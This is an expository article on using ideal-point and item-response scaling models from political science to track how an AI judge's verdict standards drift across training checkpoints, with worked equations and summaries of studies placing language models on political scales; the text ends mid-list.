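# Tracking value drift across model checkpoints with ideal-point scaling

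## AI judges, training checkpoints and the question of drift

An AI judge is a language model, or a reward model derived from one, that people use to approve, reject, score or compare texts and actions. A reward model takes in a text and returns a number for its quality. Political scientists use ideal-point scaling, a family of statistical methods, to estimate the positions of legislators and court justices, and whether those positions have changed, from their votes alone. An AI judge's decisions also form a voting record, and its standards can change during training. It is an open question whether ideal-point scaling can track those changes.

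### What AI judges are for

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes the common setup, in which a prompt instructs a powerful language model to evaluate the output of other models. Each case the judge evaluates is an *item*, and each recorded answer is a *verdict*, which can be a yes or no, a grade, or a choice between two texts. People use AI judges mostly because they cost far less than human graders.

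Judges also supply the feedback that other models learn from. A model writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so the model gradually comes to produce what the judge favours. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a judge model reads an answer and returns Yes or No for each criterion of a rubric, and the reward is a weighted sum of those verdicts. One variant attaches a small classifier to the judge and keeps both frozen, so only the model that writes the answers changes.

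According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek instead has the model in training judge its own attempts at tasks that no simple rule can check, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. A shift in the model's standards as a judge therefore affects the next round of its own training.

AI judges also review research outside the laboratories. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave every main-track submission an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. Guo then had successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus judge the same 24 conference submissions. The February 2026 version placed 82% of the papers on the accept side, the September version placed 12% there, and human reviewers placed 31% there. An acceptance threshold tuned to the February version would have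 been unusable with the September one.

### Checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and the series of checkpoints from one training run is a *lineage*. The public versions of a commercial model are also checkpoints, but outsiders rarely know whether a new version continues the old run or starts a new one, so they can't assume that two releases under the same brand name belong to the same lineage.

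Training usually passes through several stages:

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model went through 33 trillion such pieces.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model instructions paired with good responses and makes those responses more likely.
- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and pushes the model towards the chosen kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model.
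- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own answers and strengthens whatever earns a high reward from a judge, a reward model or an automatic test.

The last two overlap because one standard form of preference optimisation trains a reward model on human comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Developers don't all use the stages in the same order, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) names its checkpoints by their training history. The label S₀.₅D₁.₀G₀.₃ stands for supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, and each subscript gives the mix of training data at that stage.

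Experimenters choose how often to save checkpoints. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved one every 500 steps on one fine-tuning dataset and every 100 on another. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) covers 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, 14 of them from the reinforcement-learning stage. The checkpoints are 25 steps apart early in that stage and more than 300 apart towards the end. A change from one checkpoint to the next can therefore cover very different amounts of training, even within one lineage.

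### Position and accuracy

A judge's *evaluative position* is the pattern of its verdicts on contestable cases. The definition refers only to behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as a value or an opinion.

A case is contestable if it calls for a normative judgement. Bhatia and colleagues use immigration to show how this differs from a factual question. Whether a country should stop immigration is a question of value, while the current immigration rate is a matter of fact. An AI judge may have to answer both kinds of question, for example by checking a sum in a reply and deciding whether the reply's bluntness is acceptable.

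The sum has a right answer, so accuracy is the natural measure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight judges by accuracy on datasets with known labels, including a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Those labels show whether a changed verdict is a gain or a loss, but on contestable cases, calling a change an improvement requires a standard from outside the data.

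Many real tasks mix the two. Peer review has some factual content, yet across 36,464 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, Guo found that one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the mean of the other two. On 57 papers, the February and September versions of Opus ranked the submissions similarly (a correlation of 0.73), but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. The two versions differed mainly in how good they required a paper to be. There is no answer key for where to set that bar, and accuracy scores alone would be a poor guide to how it moves.

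### A small table of verdicts

Suppose an AI judge decides whether a chatbot's replies may go out to users. Six replies serve as items: one states the maximum dose of a common painkiller, one tells an author that her novel is dull, one satirizes a named politician, one explains how lock picks work, one takes sides on rent control, and one describes how to get around a newspaper's paywall. Three checkpoints of the judge give verdicts on all six, as do two outside judges, P and Q, whose weights stay frozen. The verdicts in this example are invented.

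| | 1 Dose | 2 Novel | 3 Satire | 4 Locks | 5 Rent | 6 Paywall | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 (after supervised fine-tuning) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 4 |
| Checkpoint 2 (after preference optimisation) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | 3 |
| Checkpoint 3 (after reinforcement learning) | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | 3 |
| Outside judge P | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 5 |
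| Outside judge Q | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 2 |

The four rows of the table other than checkpoint 3 fit a single ordering of the items, in which each judge approves everything from the left up to some cut-off and rejects the rest. P's cut-off is far to the right and Q's is far to the left. Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the judge's cut-off moves one item towards Q, which is what a shift along a scale from permissive to strict would look like.

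The approval rate is three out of six at both checkpoint 2 and checkpoint 3, but two verdicts flipped in opposite directions. Checkpoint 3 approves the paywall reply, which every other row rejects, and rejects the satire, which only Q had rejected. No cut-off on the shared ordering produces that set of verdicts. A second consideration may have come into play, such as a new indifference to copyright, or both flips may be accidents, and six items are too few to tell which.

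The fall from four approvals to three is no easier to interpret, because one flipped verdict is well within what chance could produce. When Guo ran the same Opus version twice on the same papers, one paper crossed the acceptance line. Between the February and September versions, 15 of 22 papers fell below it, a change that is hard to put down to chance.

The wording around the item matters too. When Guo replaced the lengthy standing instructions in the program that ran the February model with a single line, the model's acceptance rate dropped from 82% to 57% with no change to the weights. The same replacement did not change the September model's ratings. If a laboratory rewrites its judging prompt between two checkpoints, the acceptance rate can change by as much as it would from many training runs, and the two checkpoints can react differently to the rewrite.

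The table holds the items fixed, but a judge in use keeps receiving new cases, and during training those cases come from a model that is also changing. A lower approval rate may then reflect worse replies rather than a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a set of human-labelled cases that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The cases and labels never change, so a lasting shift in those scores must come from the judge.

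Even with fixed items and a fixed prompt, a change in a judge's scores may come from the last step, where it turns an assessment into a verdict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared two versions of the open model Mistral-Small as judges of 300 research proposals. The newer version's mean score was more lenient, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments remained specific to each proposal, and when it only had to list defects, it still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. The newer version had largely stopped using the scale to separate proposals, so it would be a mistake to describe it as having adopted a more lenient position.

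Guo's experiments similarly separate the Opus decline into two parts. Guo removed the scores from each version's written critiques and had both versions rate both sets. The later critiques alone lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, averaged over the two raters. Another 30 points came from the step between critique and verdict. The February version accepted far more papers in its own reviews than when it rated its own critiques alone (82% against 36% on the first set of papers), and this gap was much smaller in the September version. The September version therefore wrote more damaging critiques and was also less likely to accept a paper despite them, two changes that an acceptance rate alone can't distinguish.

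Model updates do not shift AI judges in a predictable direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures severity, a judge's general tendency to give low scores, on essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are marked out of 1,000. Two successive updates to the model Claude Sonnet shifted its severity by 45 points in one direction and then by 133 points in the other.

*Drift* must mean a lasting change in a judge's position between checkpoints that exceeds measurement noise, not just a changed approval rate. Before calling a change drift, researchers have to rule out prompt changes, new items and a collapsed scale.

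### A court whose members can be copied

Political scientists have faced many of these problems with human voters. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) write that researchers have been trying to measure the ideological positions of voters, legislators and other elites for more than four decades, and they apply their own model to votes in the US Supreme Court and Congress. The central quantity is the *ideal point*, the position on an unobserved scale that best accounts for a voter's record. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) describes the task as finding the ideal points that make the observed matrix of votes most likely.

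An AI judge in training resembles a justice on such a court. Its checkpoints correspond to the justice's years on the bench, items to cases, and frozen outside judges to colleagues whose views never change. Unlike the table above, the court has new cases every year. A justice who sides with the government more often this term may have changed position, or may have heard cases in which the government had the better argument. Nobody can retest the justice on cases from ten years ago without the justice remembering them.

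An experimenter can load an old checkpoint and ask about the same item as often as needed, because separate sessions share no memory. But the weights can still hold information about the item from training. In Guo's study, a recent Opus version correctly named the first author of 27 already decided papers from their titles alone, and gave no wrong names. An earlier version accepted all 11 decided papers that it reported recognising, where Guo expected 5. Items meant for repeated use, and their outcomes, therefore have to stay out of the training data.

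Researchers can copy a checkpoint and train each copy differently, which they can't do with a human judge. The work on value preferences mentioned above, for example, starts a DPO run and a GRPO run from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. But a thousand sessions with one checkpoint are still data on a single judge, even though they measure that checkpoint's noise very well.

The third difference is that each checkpoint starts from the weights of its predecessor, so neighbours in a lineage tend to share quirks as well as standards. Five consecutive checkpoints rejecting the same item is therefore much weaker evidence about the item than five rejections from unrelated judges. Descent is also useful, because it makes small changes between consecutive checkpoints more plausible than large ones and, where a run branches, gives the lineages a known common ancestor.

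### The missing study

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that fits a dynamic ideal-point model to the checkpoints of an AI judge. Such a model allows a voter's position to shift from one period to the next. Several published studies are similar in different respects.

The closest work in method is *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025). They applied item response theory, which relates a person's chance of answering correctly to their ability and the question's properties, to between 61 and 94 pretraining checkpoints of each of six language models. They estimated the questions' properties from the results of 102 other models. They traced ability on questions with right answers, and estimated each checkpoint separately, without modelling how one position leads to the next. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera,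 Shah and colleagues (2026) gave more than 5,000 safety questions to 192 models. They found that three short tests of 25 items each recover most of the result, and suggest running such tests at many more checkpoints than is usual.

The closest work on this subject is by Bhatia and colleagues, who tracked values through training. They put 550 value-laden questions to successive checkpoints and recorded the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers. They did not use the models as judges or fit a scaling model to the shares. *Where do LLM values come from* also compares a model's values after each training stage, without estimating ideal points.

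Researchers have already applied ideal-point scaling to language models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) has a panel of models vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from the US Congress and places them on the same map as the legislators, but the panel consists of different finished models, not checkpoints of one model. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses finished models as its seven AI judges, and it varies the prompt by adding a typo, inserting extra line breaks or paraphrasing.

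The case for applying ideal-point scaling to an AI judge's checkpoints therefore has to draw on work done for other purposes. Political science provides models of voters whose positions change over time, test theory provides ways to keep a scale constant, and studies of changing language models provide evidence of how training affects verdicts.

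## How votes reveal an ideal point

Ideal-point models assume that each voter has a preferred position, or ideal point, on a line. Each vote is a choice between two outcomes on the same line, and the voter usually picks the nearer one. The analyst sees only the votes and uses them to estimate the positions of both the voters and the outcomes.

For an AI judge, the line runs from strict to permissive, with higher numbers more permissive. Approving the reply about lock picks from the earlier table amounts to a policy of sending such replies, and rejecting it amounts to a policy of withholding them. Each policy has a place on the line.

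### From distances to a probability

Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, derive the model for justices of the US Supreme Court in a few lines of algebra. Call the judge's ideal point θ, the position of the yes outcome y and that of the no outcome n. The value of each outcome to the judge, its *utility*, falls with the square of its distance from θ. A random error covers everything that the line leaves out:

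utility of yes = −(θ − y)² + e₁

utility of no = −(θ − n)² + e₂

The judge says yes when the first is larger than the second. Subtract the second from the first and multiply out the squares. The two θ² terms cancel, which leaves

(n² − y²) + 2(y − n)θ + (e₁ − e₂), or for short, α + βθ + ε.

The verdict is yes when this sum is above zero. Martin and Quinn assume that ε is normally distributed with mean 0, and they fix its variance at 1 because the votes can't determine it separately. The probability of a yes is then Φ(α + βθ). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

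The intercept α, which Luque and Sosa (2022) call the approval parameter in *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, sets how readily a judge at θ = 0 votes yes. The discrimination β is twice the signed distance from the no outcome to the yes outcome, so its magnitude is large when the two policies lie far apart, and its sign gives the direction. If the item were a refusal to explain lock picks, strict judges would approve it and permissive ones would not, and β would be negative. A negative β is ordinary in a set of replies to be judged, although in an exam it usually means that the question is bad, as Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) note in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*.

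A judge located at −α/β is equally likely to say yes or no. This is the item's *cut point*, and substituting the definitions of α and β shows that it lies at (y + n)/2, halfway between the two outcomes. (Some authors, including Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, give α the opposite sign, so their cut point is α/β.)

Describing an AI judge as having a "utility" function need not imply that the judge wants anything. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) say in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* that even for legislators this description has an "as if" quality. One can read the function as a summary of how often voters at different positions choose each option.

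### Which items carry information

Suppose the lock-pick item has α = −0.4 and β = 1.2. Its cut point is 0.33, and its rejection and approval outcomes lie at about 0.03 and 0.63. A checkpoint at θ = 0.5 approves with probability Φ(0.2), or 0.58. If training moves the judge to θ = 1.5, the probability rises to Φ(1.4), or 0.92.

If another item has the same α but a β of 0.1, the same move by the judge raises the probability of approval only from 0.36 to 0.40. The two outcomes may be nearly the same on this scale, or verdicts on the item may depend mostly on something else, such as whether the judge notices an arithmetic slip. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) defines β as twice the distance between the outcomes divided by the spread of the errors, so a small β can come from a small distance or a large spread, and we can't tell which from the votes.

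Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about θ. For a single verdict in this model, it is β²φ²/[Φ(1 − Φ)], where φ is the height of the normal bell curve and φ and Φ are both evaluated at α + βθ. For a judge at θ = 0.5, the first item gives 0.90 and the second 0.006. If the item parameters were already known, 25 items like the first would place the judge with a standard error of about 0.2. With 25 items like the second, the standard error would be about 2.6, too large to be useful on a scale where most judges lie between −2 and 2.

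Even a steep item is informative only near its cut point. For a judge at θ = 3, the first item's information falls to 0.01, because approval is almost certain and so adds little evidence about θ. A test set for tracking a lineage therefore needs steep items with cut points spread across the range the judge might cross in training.

Unanimous items are the limiting case. If every judge approves a reply, a large enough α explains all the verdicts wherever the judges are, so the item gives no information about their positions. Martin and Quinn dropped the Supreme Court's unanimous cases for this reason. Keeping them would also have somewhat distorted the justices' estimated positions, because the model's prior assumptions pull extreme values of α back towards zero.

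All five voters in the earlier table approve the painkiller reply and the reply about the dull novel, so only the other four items help estimate anyone's position. But whether a vote is unanimous depends on who is on the panel. If a harsher outside judge rejected the reply about the novel, that item would become informative too, so a varied panel of outside judges makes more items usable.

### NOMINATE, the Bayesian model and the test model

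Poole and Rosenthal's NOMINATE, from the 1980s, is the best-known method for estimating ideal points in the US Congress. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers later proposed the Bayesian model with the quadratic utilities used above. Their model has the same form as the two-parameter model of educational testing, in which θ is a student's ability and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination.

| | NOMINATE | Bayesian item-response model | Two-parameter test model |
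|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of θ | Position | Position | Ability |
| Utility | Bell-shaped (Gaussian) | Quadratic | None needed |
| Curve for a yes | Logistic | Normal (Φ) or logistic | Normal or logistic |
| Estimation | Alternating maximum likelihood | Simulation of the posterior distribution | Several methods; abilities often treated as random draws |
| Usual interest | Voters | Voters | Questions |

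An even simpler test model, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination, so the probability of a correct answer depends only on θ minus the difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies item response theory to language models that grade short answers. There, θ measures grading skill, so a higher value is better. On an ideal-point scale, neither end is better, but the equations are the same under both interpretations.

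NOMINATE and the Bayesian model differ most in how they treat outcomes far from a voter. The Bayesian model's quadratic utility falls ever faster with distance, while NOMINATE's bell-shaped utility levels off. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighters. Under quadratic utility, the gap between buying 1,000 and 998 aircraft (3,996 units of utility) is far larger than the gap between 60 and 58 (236 units). Under bell-shaped utility, the legislator is nearly indifferent between 1,000 and 998.

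Carroll and colleagues fitted a model that could mix the two shapes, and the estimated utilities of legislators were very nearly bell-shaped across almost the whole history of Congress. Clinton and Jackman had doubted that votes alone could show which shape was right. The choice of shape made little difference to the recovered positions. Clinton and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates for the 106th House of Representatives correlated at 0.996.

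That agreement came from 440 legislators and about a thousand votes that fitted one dimension well. A checkpoint that training has moved far from the items' cut points is a harder case. Its verdicts are almost certain under the quadratic model, so a few odd ones can pull the estimate strongly back towards the middle, whereas NOMINATE dampens the effect of odd votes. Bafumi and colleagues instead suggest adding a small chance, at most 10% in each direction, that a vote goes the unexpected way whatever the voter's position. That allowance would suit an AI judge that sometimes garbles its output format.

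Estimation methods also differ. NOMINATE finds the best ideal points with the vote parameters held fixed, then the best vote parameters with the ideal points held fixed, and repeats. Clinton and Jackman warn that this procedure can stop short of the best overall solution. NOMINATE originally computed a legislator's standard error as if the vote parameters were known exactly, and Lewis and Poole argue that these standard errors are probably too small. They propose a bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates new votes from the fitted model and re-estimates both sets of parameters.

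The Bayesian method uses simulation from the start. As Clinton and colleagues explain, if the utilities and ideal points were known, the item parameters would follow from an ordinary regression, and if the utilities and item parameters were known, so would the ideal points. The algorithm begins with arbitrary values and cycles through three steps:

1. Draw a value of α + βθ + ε for every vote, positive if the vote was yes and negative if it was no.
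2. Draw the item parameters, given those values and the current ideal points.
3. Draw the ideal points, given those values and the new item parameters.

After many thousands of rounds, the draws show which combinations of positions and parameters are plausible given the votes. We can then answer questions about drift by counting draws. If checkpoint 3 is stricter than checkpoint 2 in 95% of them, the probability that it is stricter is 0.95, given the statistical model. Clinton and colleagues counted draws in the same way to estimate a 0.98 probability that Susan Collins was the median member of the 106th Senate.

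The Bayesian version also uses more of the lopsided votes. By default, NOMINATE discards votes where the losing side has under 2.5% of the total, which left 871 votes for the 106th House. Clinton and colleagues used all 1,073 non-unanimous votes, and the extra ones helped separate the most extreme Democrats from one another. When the voters are AI judges, a lopsided vote is a reply that only the strictest or most permissive judge on the panel treats differently.

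A panel of checkpoints has far fewer voters than the House. In one dimension, the model has one parameter for each voter and two for each item. Twenty checkpoints and ten outside judges voting on 300 items would give 9,000 verdicts for estimating 630 parameters, but each item's two parameters would depend on only 30 verdicts, 20 of them from closely related judges. Clinton and Jackman say that results inevitably depend on prior assumptions when a table of votes has few voters or few items.

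All these models also assume that errors are independent, so that once the positions are known, one verdict doesn't help predict another. Party discipline breaks this assumption in Congress, and Clinton and colleagues point out that it makes the parties look more polarised than their members are. Quirks that checkpoints inherit from a common ancestor could have a similar effect, moving the whole lineage's estimated positions away from those of the outside judges and making the shared quirks look like a difference in standards.

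### Grades and comparisons

AI judges often give a score instead of a yes or no. The *graded response model* handles scores with several cut points per item, one for each step up the scale. The probability of a score of k or higher is Φ(αₖ + βθ), where the intercept αₖ decreases as k increases.

Suppose the scores run from 1 to 4, β is 1.2, and the intercepts for reaching 2, 3 and 4 are 1.0, −0.4 and −1.8. The probability of giving the top score is 0.12 for a judge at θ = 0.5 and 0.50 for a judge at θ = 1.5. The intercept for reaching 3 is the one from the lock-pick example, so grouping the scores into "3 or more" and "less than 3" gives the same yes-or-no item as before. The full scores can show movement at three places on the θ scale instead of one, but only if the judge uses the range of scores, which the newer Mistral-Small version largely did not.

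*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fits a graded response model to AI judges' scores. In that model, θ is the quality of the text being judged, and different wordings of the prompt serve as the test questions. This setup suits a study of whether a judge measures quality consistently. To track a judge through training, θ must instead describe the checkpoint, and the cut points must describe the text.

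Pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two texts, fits the spatial model more literally. The item is the pair, and the two outcomes are the texts. *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (Chen, Ying and Zhang, 2020) models the probability of preferring one option to another as a function of the difference between their squared distances from the respondent. On a single line, that difference reduces to α + βθ, as before, and the cut point lies midway between the two texts. On a scale of bluntness, β is large if one text is much blunter than the other and near zero if they are equally blunt, even if one is far better written.

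Approve-or-reject items are vaguer because the judge sees only one of the two outcomes. The item doesn't specify whether rejection leads to a refusal, a more careful answer, or a franker one.

### When both extremes say no

Because α + βθ is a straight line in θ, each item's probability of a yes must rise or fall steadily from one end of the scale to the other. This *monotonicity* assumption follows when a voter with quadratic utility chooses between two fixed outcomes. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery show in *Ends Against the Middle* how it fails when voters have a third possibility in mind. For example, when asked whether they are happy with current immigration enforcement, some people say no because they want more of it and others because they want less.

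"The squad" was a group of left-wing Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who entered the US House in 2019. They sometimes opposed their party's bills for not going far enough, which put them on the same side as Republicans who thought the bills went too far. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report that after more than 540 votes, a version of NOMINATE ranked Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than about 86% of House Democrats. The method treated her votes with Republicans as a sign of similar views.

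A monotonic model can also misestimate how an item relates to ideology. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne*, a 2015 tax case, two conservative and two liberal justices dissented from a centrist majority for opposing reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found that the standard model estimated an almost flat curve for the case, as if the votes had nothing to do with ideology. In about a quarter of the non-unanimous cases they studied, the most extreme justices on both sides voted together.

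The same thing could happen within a single lineage. Suppose a user asks how lock picks work, and the chatbot gives a general explanation but leaves out the technique. A very cautious early checkpoint rejects the reply because the chatbot should have refused. A middle checkpoint approves it. A late, permissive checkpoint rejects it because the reply leaves out too much. The first and last checkpoints give the same verdict despite being far apart on the scale. With many such items, a monotonic model could place these two checkpoints close together and miss the largest movement in the run. A laboratory that screened its items for high β might also discard these as uninformative.

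*Unfolding models* allow the probability of a yes to peak in the middle and fall on both sides. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use the generalized graded unfolding model, which psychologists developed for survey questions. It splits each visible answer into two hidden ones, so that a no can be a "no from below" or a "no from above", and adds their probabilities. Each item has a point where approval is most likely and needs only one more parameter than in the standard model.

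Lei and Rodriguez (2023) object in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* that this model has no clear link to the spatial theory of voting. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) makes the same criticism. Lei and Rodriguez restore the link by giving each item one yes outcome and two no outcomes, one on each side of the yes outcome. The voter says yes only if they prefer the yes outcome to both no outcomes.

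For the lock-pick reply, put approval at 0, a refusal at −2 and a full explanation at 2. With quadratic utilities and the error distribution that leads to logistic curves, the probability of approval is

1 / (1 + exp(−4θ − 4) + exp(4θ − 4)).

The probability of approval is 0.12 for a checkpoint at −1.5, 0.96 for one at 0, and 0.12 again for one at 1.5. If the full explanation moves far enough up the scale, the last term vanishes and the curve becomes monotonic. The standard model is therefore a special case in which no panel member is permissive enough to reject the reply as too cautious.

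The evidence from Congress favours unfolding models, mainly for extreme members. Across the whole House, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model classified 95.3% of votes correctly, compared with 95.2% for one-dimensional NOMINATE. The gap was larger for members of the Squad, at 98.1% compared with 96.5% on all their votes, and 95.5% compared with 88.8% on their final votes on bills. Lei and Rodriguez compared models on every House from 1987 to 2022, with a penalty for complexity. Their model beat the standard Bayesian model in all 18 Houses and the graded unfolding model in all but four.

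Unfolding also gives nearly the same positions as the standard model when the standard model is correct. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 voters and 400 votes from the standard model, the positions from the two methods correlated at 0.997. The main drawback of unfolding is that it is harder to compute. Since one rejection is compatible with two distant positions, the likelihood has several peaks, and an algorithm can settle on the wrong one. To avoid this, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery run several linked simulations at once, some of which can move more widely.

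An experimenter with an AI judge can also change the question. Items that checkpoints at only one end of the scale would reject, such as a reply that gives every detail of a dangerous procedure, help show which side a checkpoint is on. Pairwise comparisons show the judge both alternatives. The judge can also choose among "too cautious", "acceptable" and "too permissive". These answers are ordered, so a graded response model can handle them without folding, provided that the reason the judge gives tracks its verdict.

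## Whether a language model has a position to estimate

Fitting an ideal-point model gives a position, θ, for any row of yes and no answers, even one generated by coin tosses, so getting a θ for a language model doesn't show that it has a position. The case for treating a language model as a voter rests on three claims: its answers stay the same when the questions are repeated, they are consistent enough for one number to predict many of them, and they fit on the same scale as the votes of people whose views are already known.

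### Models as legislators, justices and voters

The most direct test of these claims is *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked each of 43 models to vote on bills as a member of the House of Representatives, rule on cases as a Supreme Court justice, and answer a survey as a US voter. They then scaled the models' answers together with those of real people.

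| | As legislators | As justices | As voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,221 votes in Congress since 2007 | 1,749 cases, 2006 to 2026 | 46 survey questions from 2022 |
| People on the same scale | 1,327 members of Congress | 16 justices | 60,000 respondents |
| Method | W-NOMINATE, two dimensions | Bayesian item-response model, one dimension | First principal component |
| Most conservative models | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE |
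| Most liberal models | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B |

W-NOMINATE is a version of NOMINATE that gives each voter a single fixed position. In the court model, the researchers set the direction of the scale by requiring Antonin Scalia's position to be positive and Ruth Bader Ginsburg's to be negative. The principal component, the weighted sum of survey answers that varies most between respondents, accounts for 32% of the variation.

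The models looked moderate compared with members of Congress. They filled most of the gap between the two parties on the main dimension, although they were liberal on a second dimension related to civil rights. Among the justices, every model was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and a few were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, but the researchers describe most of the models as quite moderate. Among voters, every model was on the Democratic side. The most liberal models were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

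The same models look moderate compared with one group and strongly liberal compared with another. This apparent inconsistency arises partly because the three scales share no items, so each has its own zero and unit. On the first scale, "moderate" only means lying between two parties that are far apart.

But shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it, and here the order changed too. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models in the role of legislator and among the most conservative in the role of voter. GLM 5 Turbo moved in the opposite direction, although its position as a voter may rest on very few answers, since the researchers could compare its answers on only 19% of the questions when they reworded the survey prompt. Either the role changed the models' standards, or the bills and the survey questions measure different things.

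Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models, without role-play, to vote for or against 2,701 real motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They fitted a formula that predicts experts' ratings of each party from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The formula placed the models around the centre-left in all three countries.

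Even there, the summary depends on the method. The models voted most often with left-wing Dutch parties, but the formula gave them cultural scores of about 5 to 6, on a scale where higher numbers are more traditional and the progressive parties score 1 to 2.

### Centrists and coin-tossers

Aldahoul and colleagues measured the consistency of the models' survey answers by coding conservative answers as +1 and liberal answers as −1, then taking the variance. The models averaged 0.60, close to the 0.61 of strong partisans and below the median voter's 0.79. For bills and cases, the researchers coded which party's majority each model had sided with. The median variance was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases. They conclude that models take consistent positions on surveys but not on bills and cases, where it is rarely clear from the text which side is conservative.

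The variance can't support a conclusion that strong. With answers coded this way, it equals 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of conservative answers, so it depends only on that share. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 18% conservative answers, and 0.99 to about 45% or 55%.

A legislator who stands exactly midway between the parties and never makes an error sides with each party about half the time, because some bills have their cut point to her left and others to her right. Her variance is therefore close to 1. A legislator who tosses a coin has the same variance, and a scaling program will probably put both near the middle. But the cut points predict only the centrist's votes, so researchers who want to know whether a model is moderate or merely erratic have to check whether the cut points predict its answers.

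Averaging over prompts can place a model near the political centre even if its answers don't reflect a political position. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions, under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. They varied the order of the options so that a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, averages out to the exact centre of the test's map. They warn that the near-centre positions of their smallest models may therefore reflect a weak signal rather than centrism.

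Erratic answers can also produce an extreme position. Ideal-point scaling placed Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 43 models, among the most liberal legislators. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the answer choices on a set of bills, the model's agreement with itself was −0.10 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A simple count of how often each model agreed with each party in the 118th Congress put Llama 3.2 among the most Republican-leaning models.

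Consistency can also come from the items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a single judge with a single prompt provides no variation between scorers. If some of the replies it marks are good in every respect and others bad in every respect, that alone will make its verdicts look consistent. As a check, the paper proposes computing the same statistic on the correct verdicts and comparing the two results. Contestable cases have no correct verdicts to compare with, but the outside judges on a panel can supply the missing variation.

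### Repeats, rewordings and refusals

Aldahoul and colleagues found that 31 models, some of them older than the ones on the map, rarely contradicted themselves when given the same prompt again, with a median kappa above 0.95. They had set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, so near-perfect repetition was expected. The result shows that one run is enough to record the answer to that exact prompt, but it gives little evidence about whether the answer reflects a standard.

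Rewording is a harder test. The researchers changed the survey prompt in five ways and compared each model's answers with its original ones on 92 questions. Among the 33 models that took a stance on at least half the questions every time, agreement on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two sets of answers, averaged:

- 0.77 when the prompt still asked for a voter's view but used a different verb;
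- 0.72 when it left out the pretence and just asked for support or opposition;
- 0.62 when it asked the model to answer "as an LLM".

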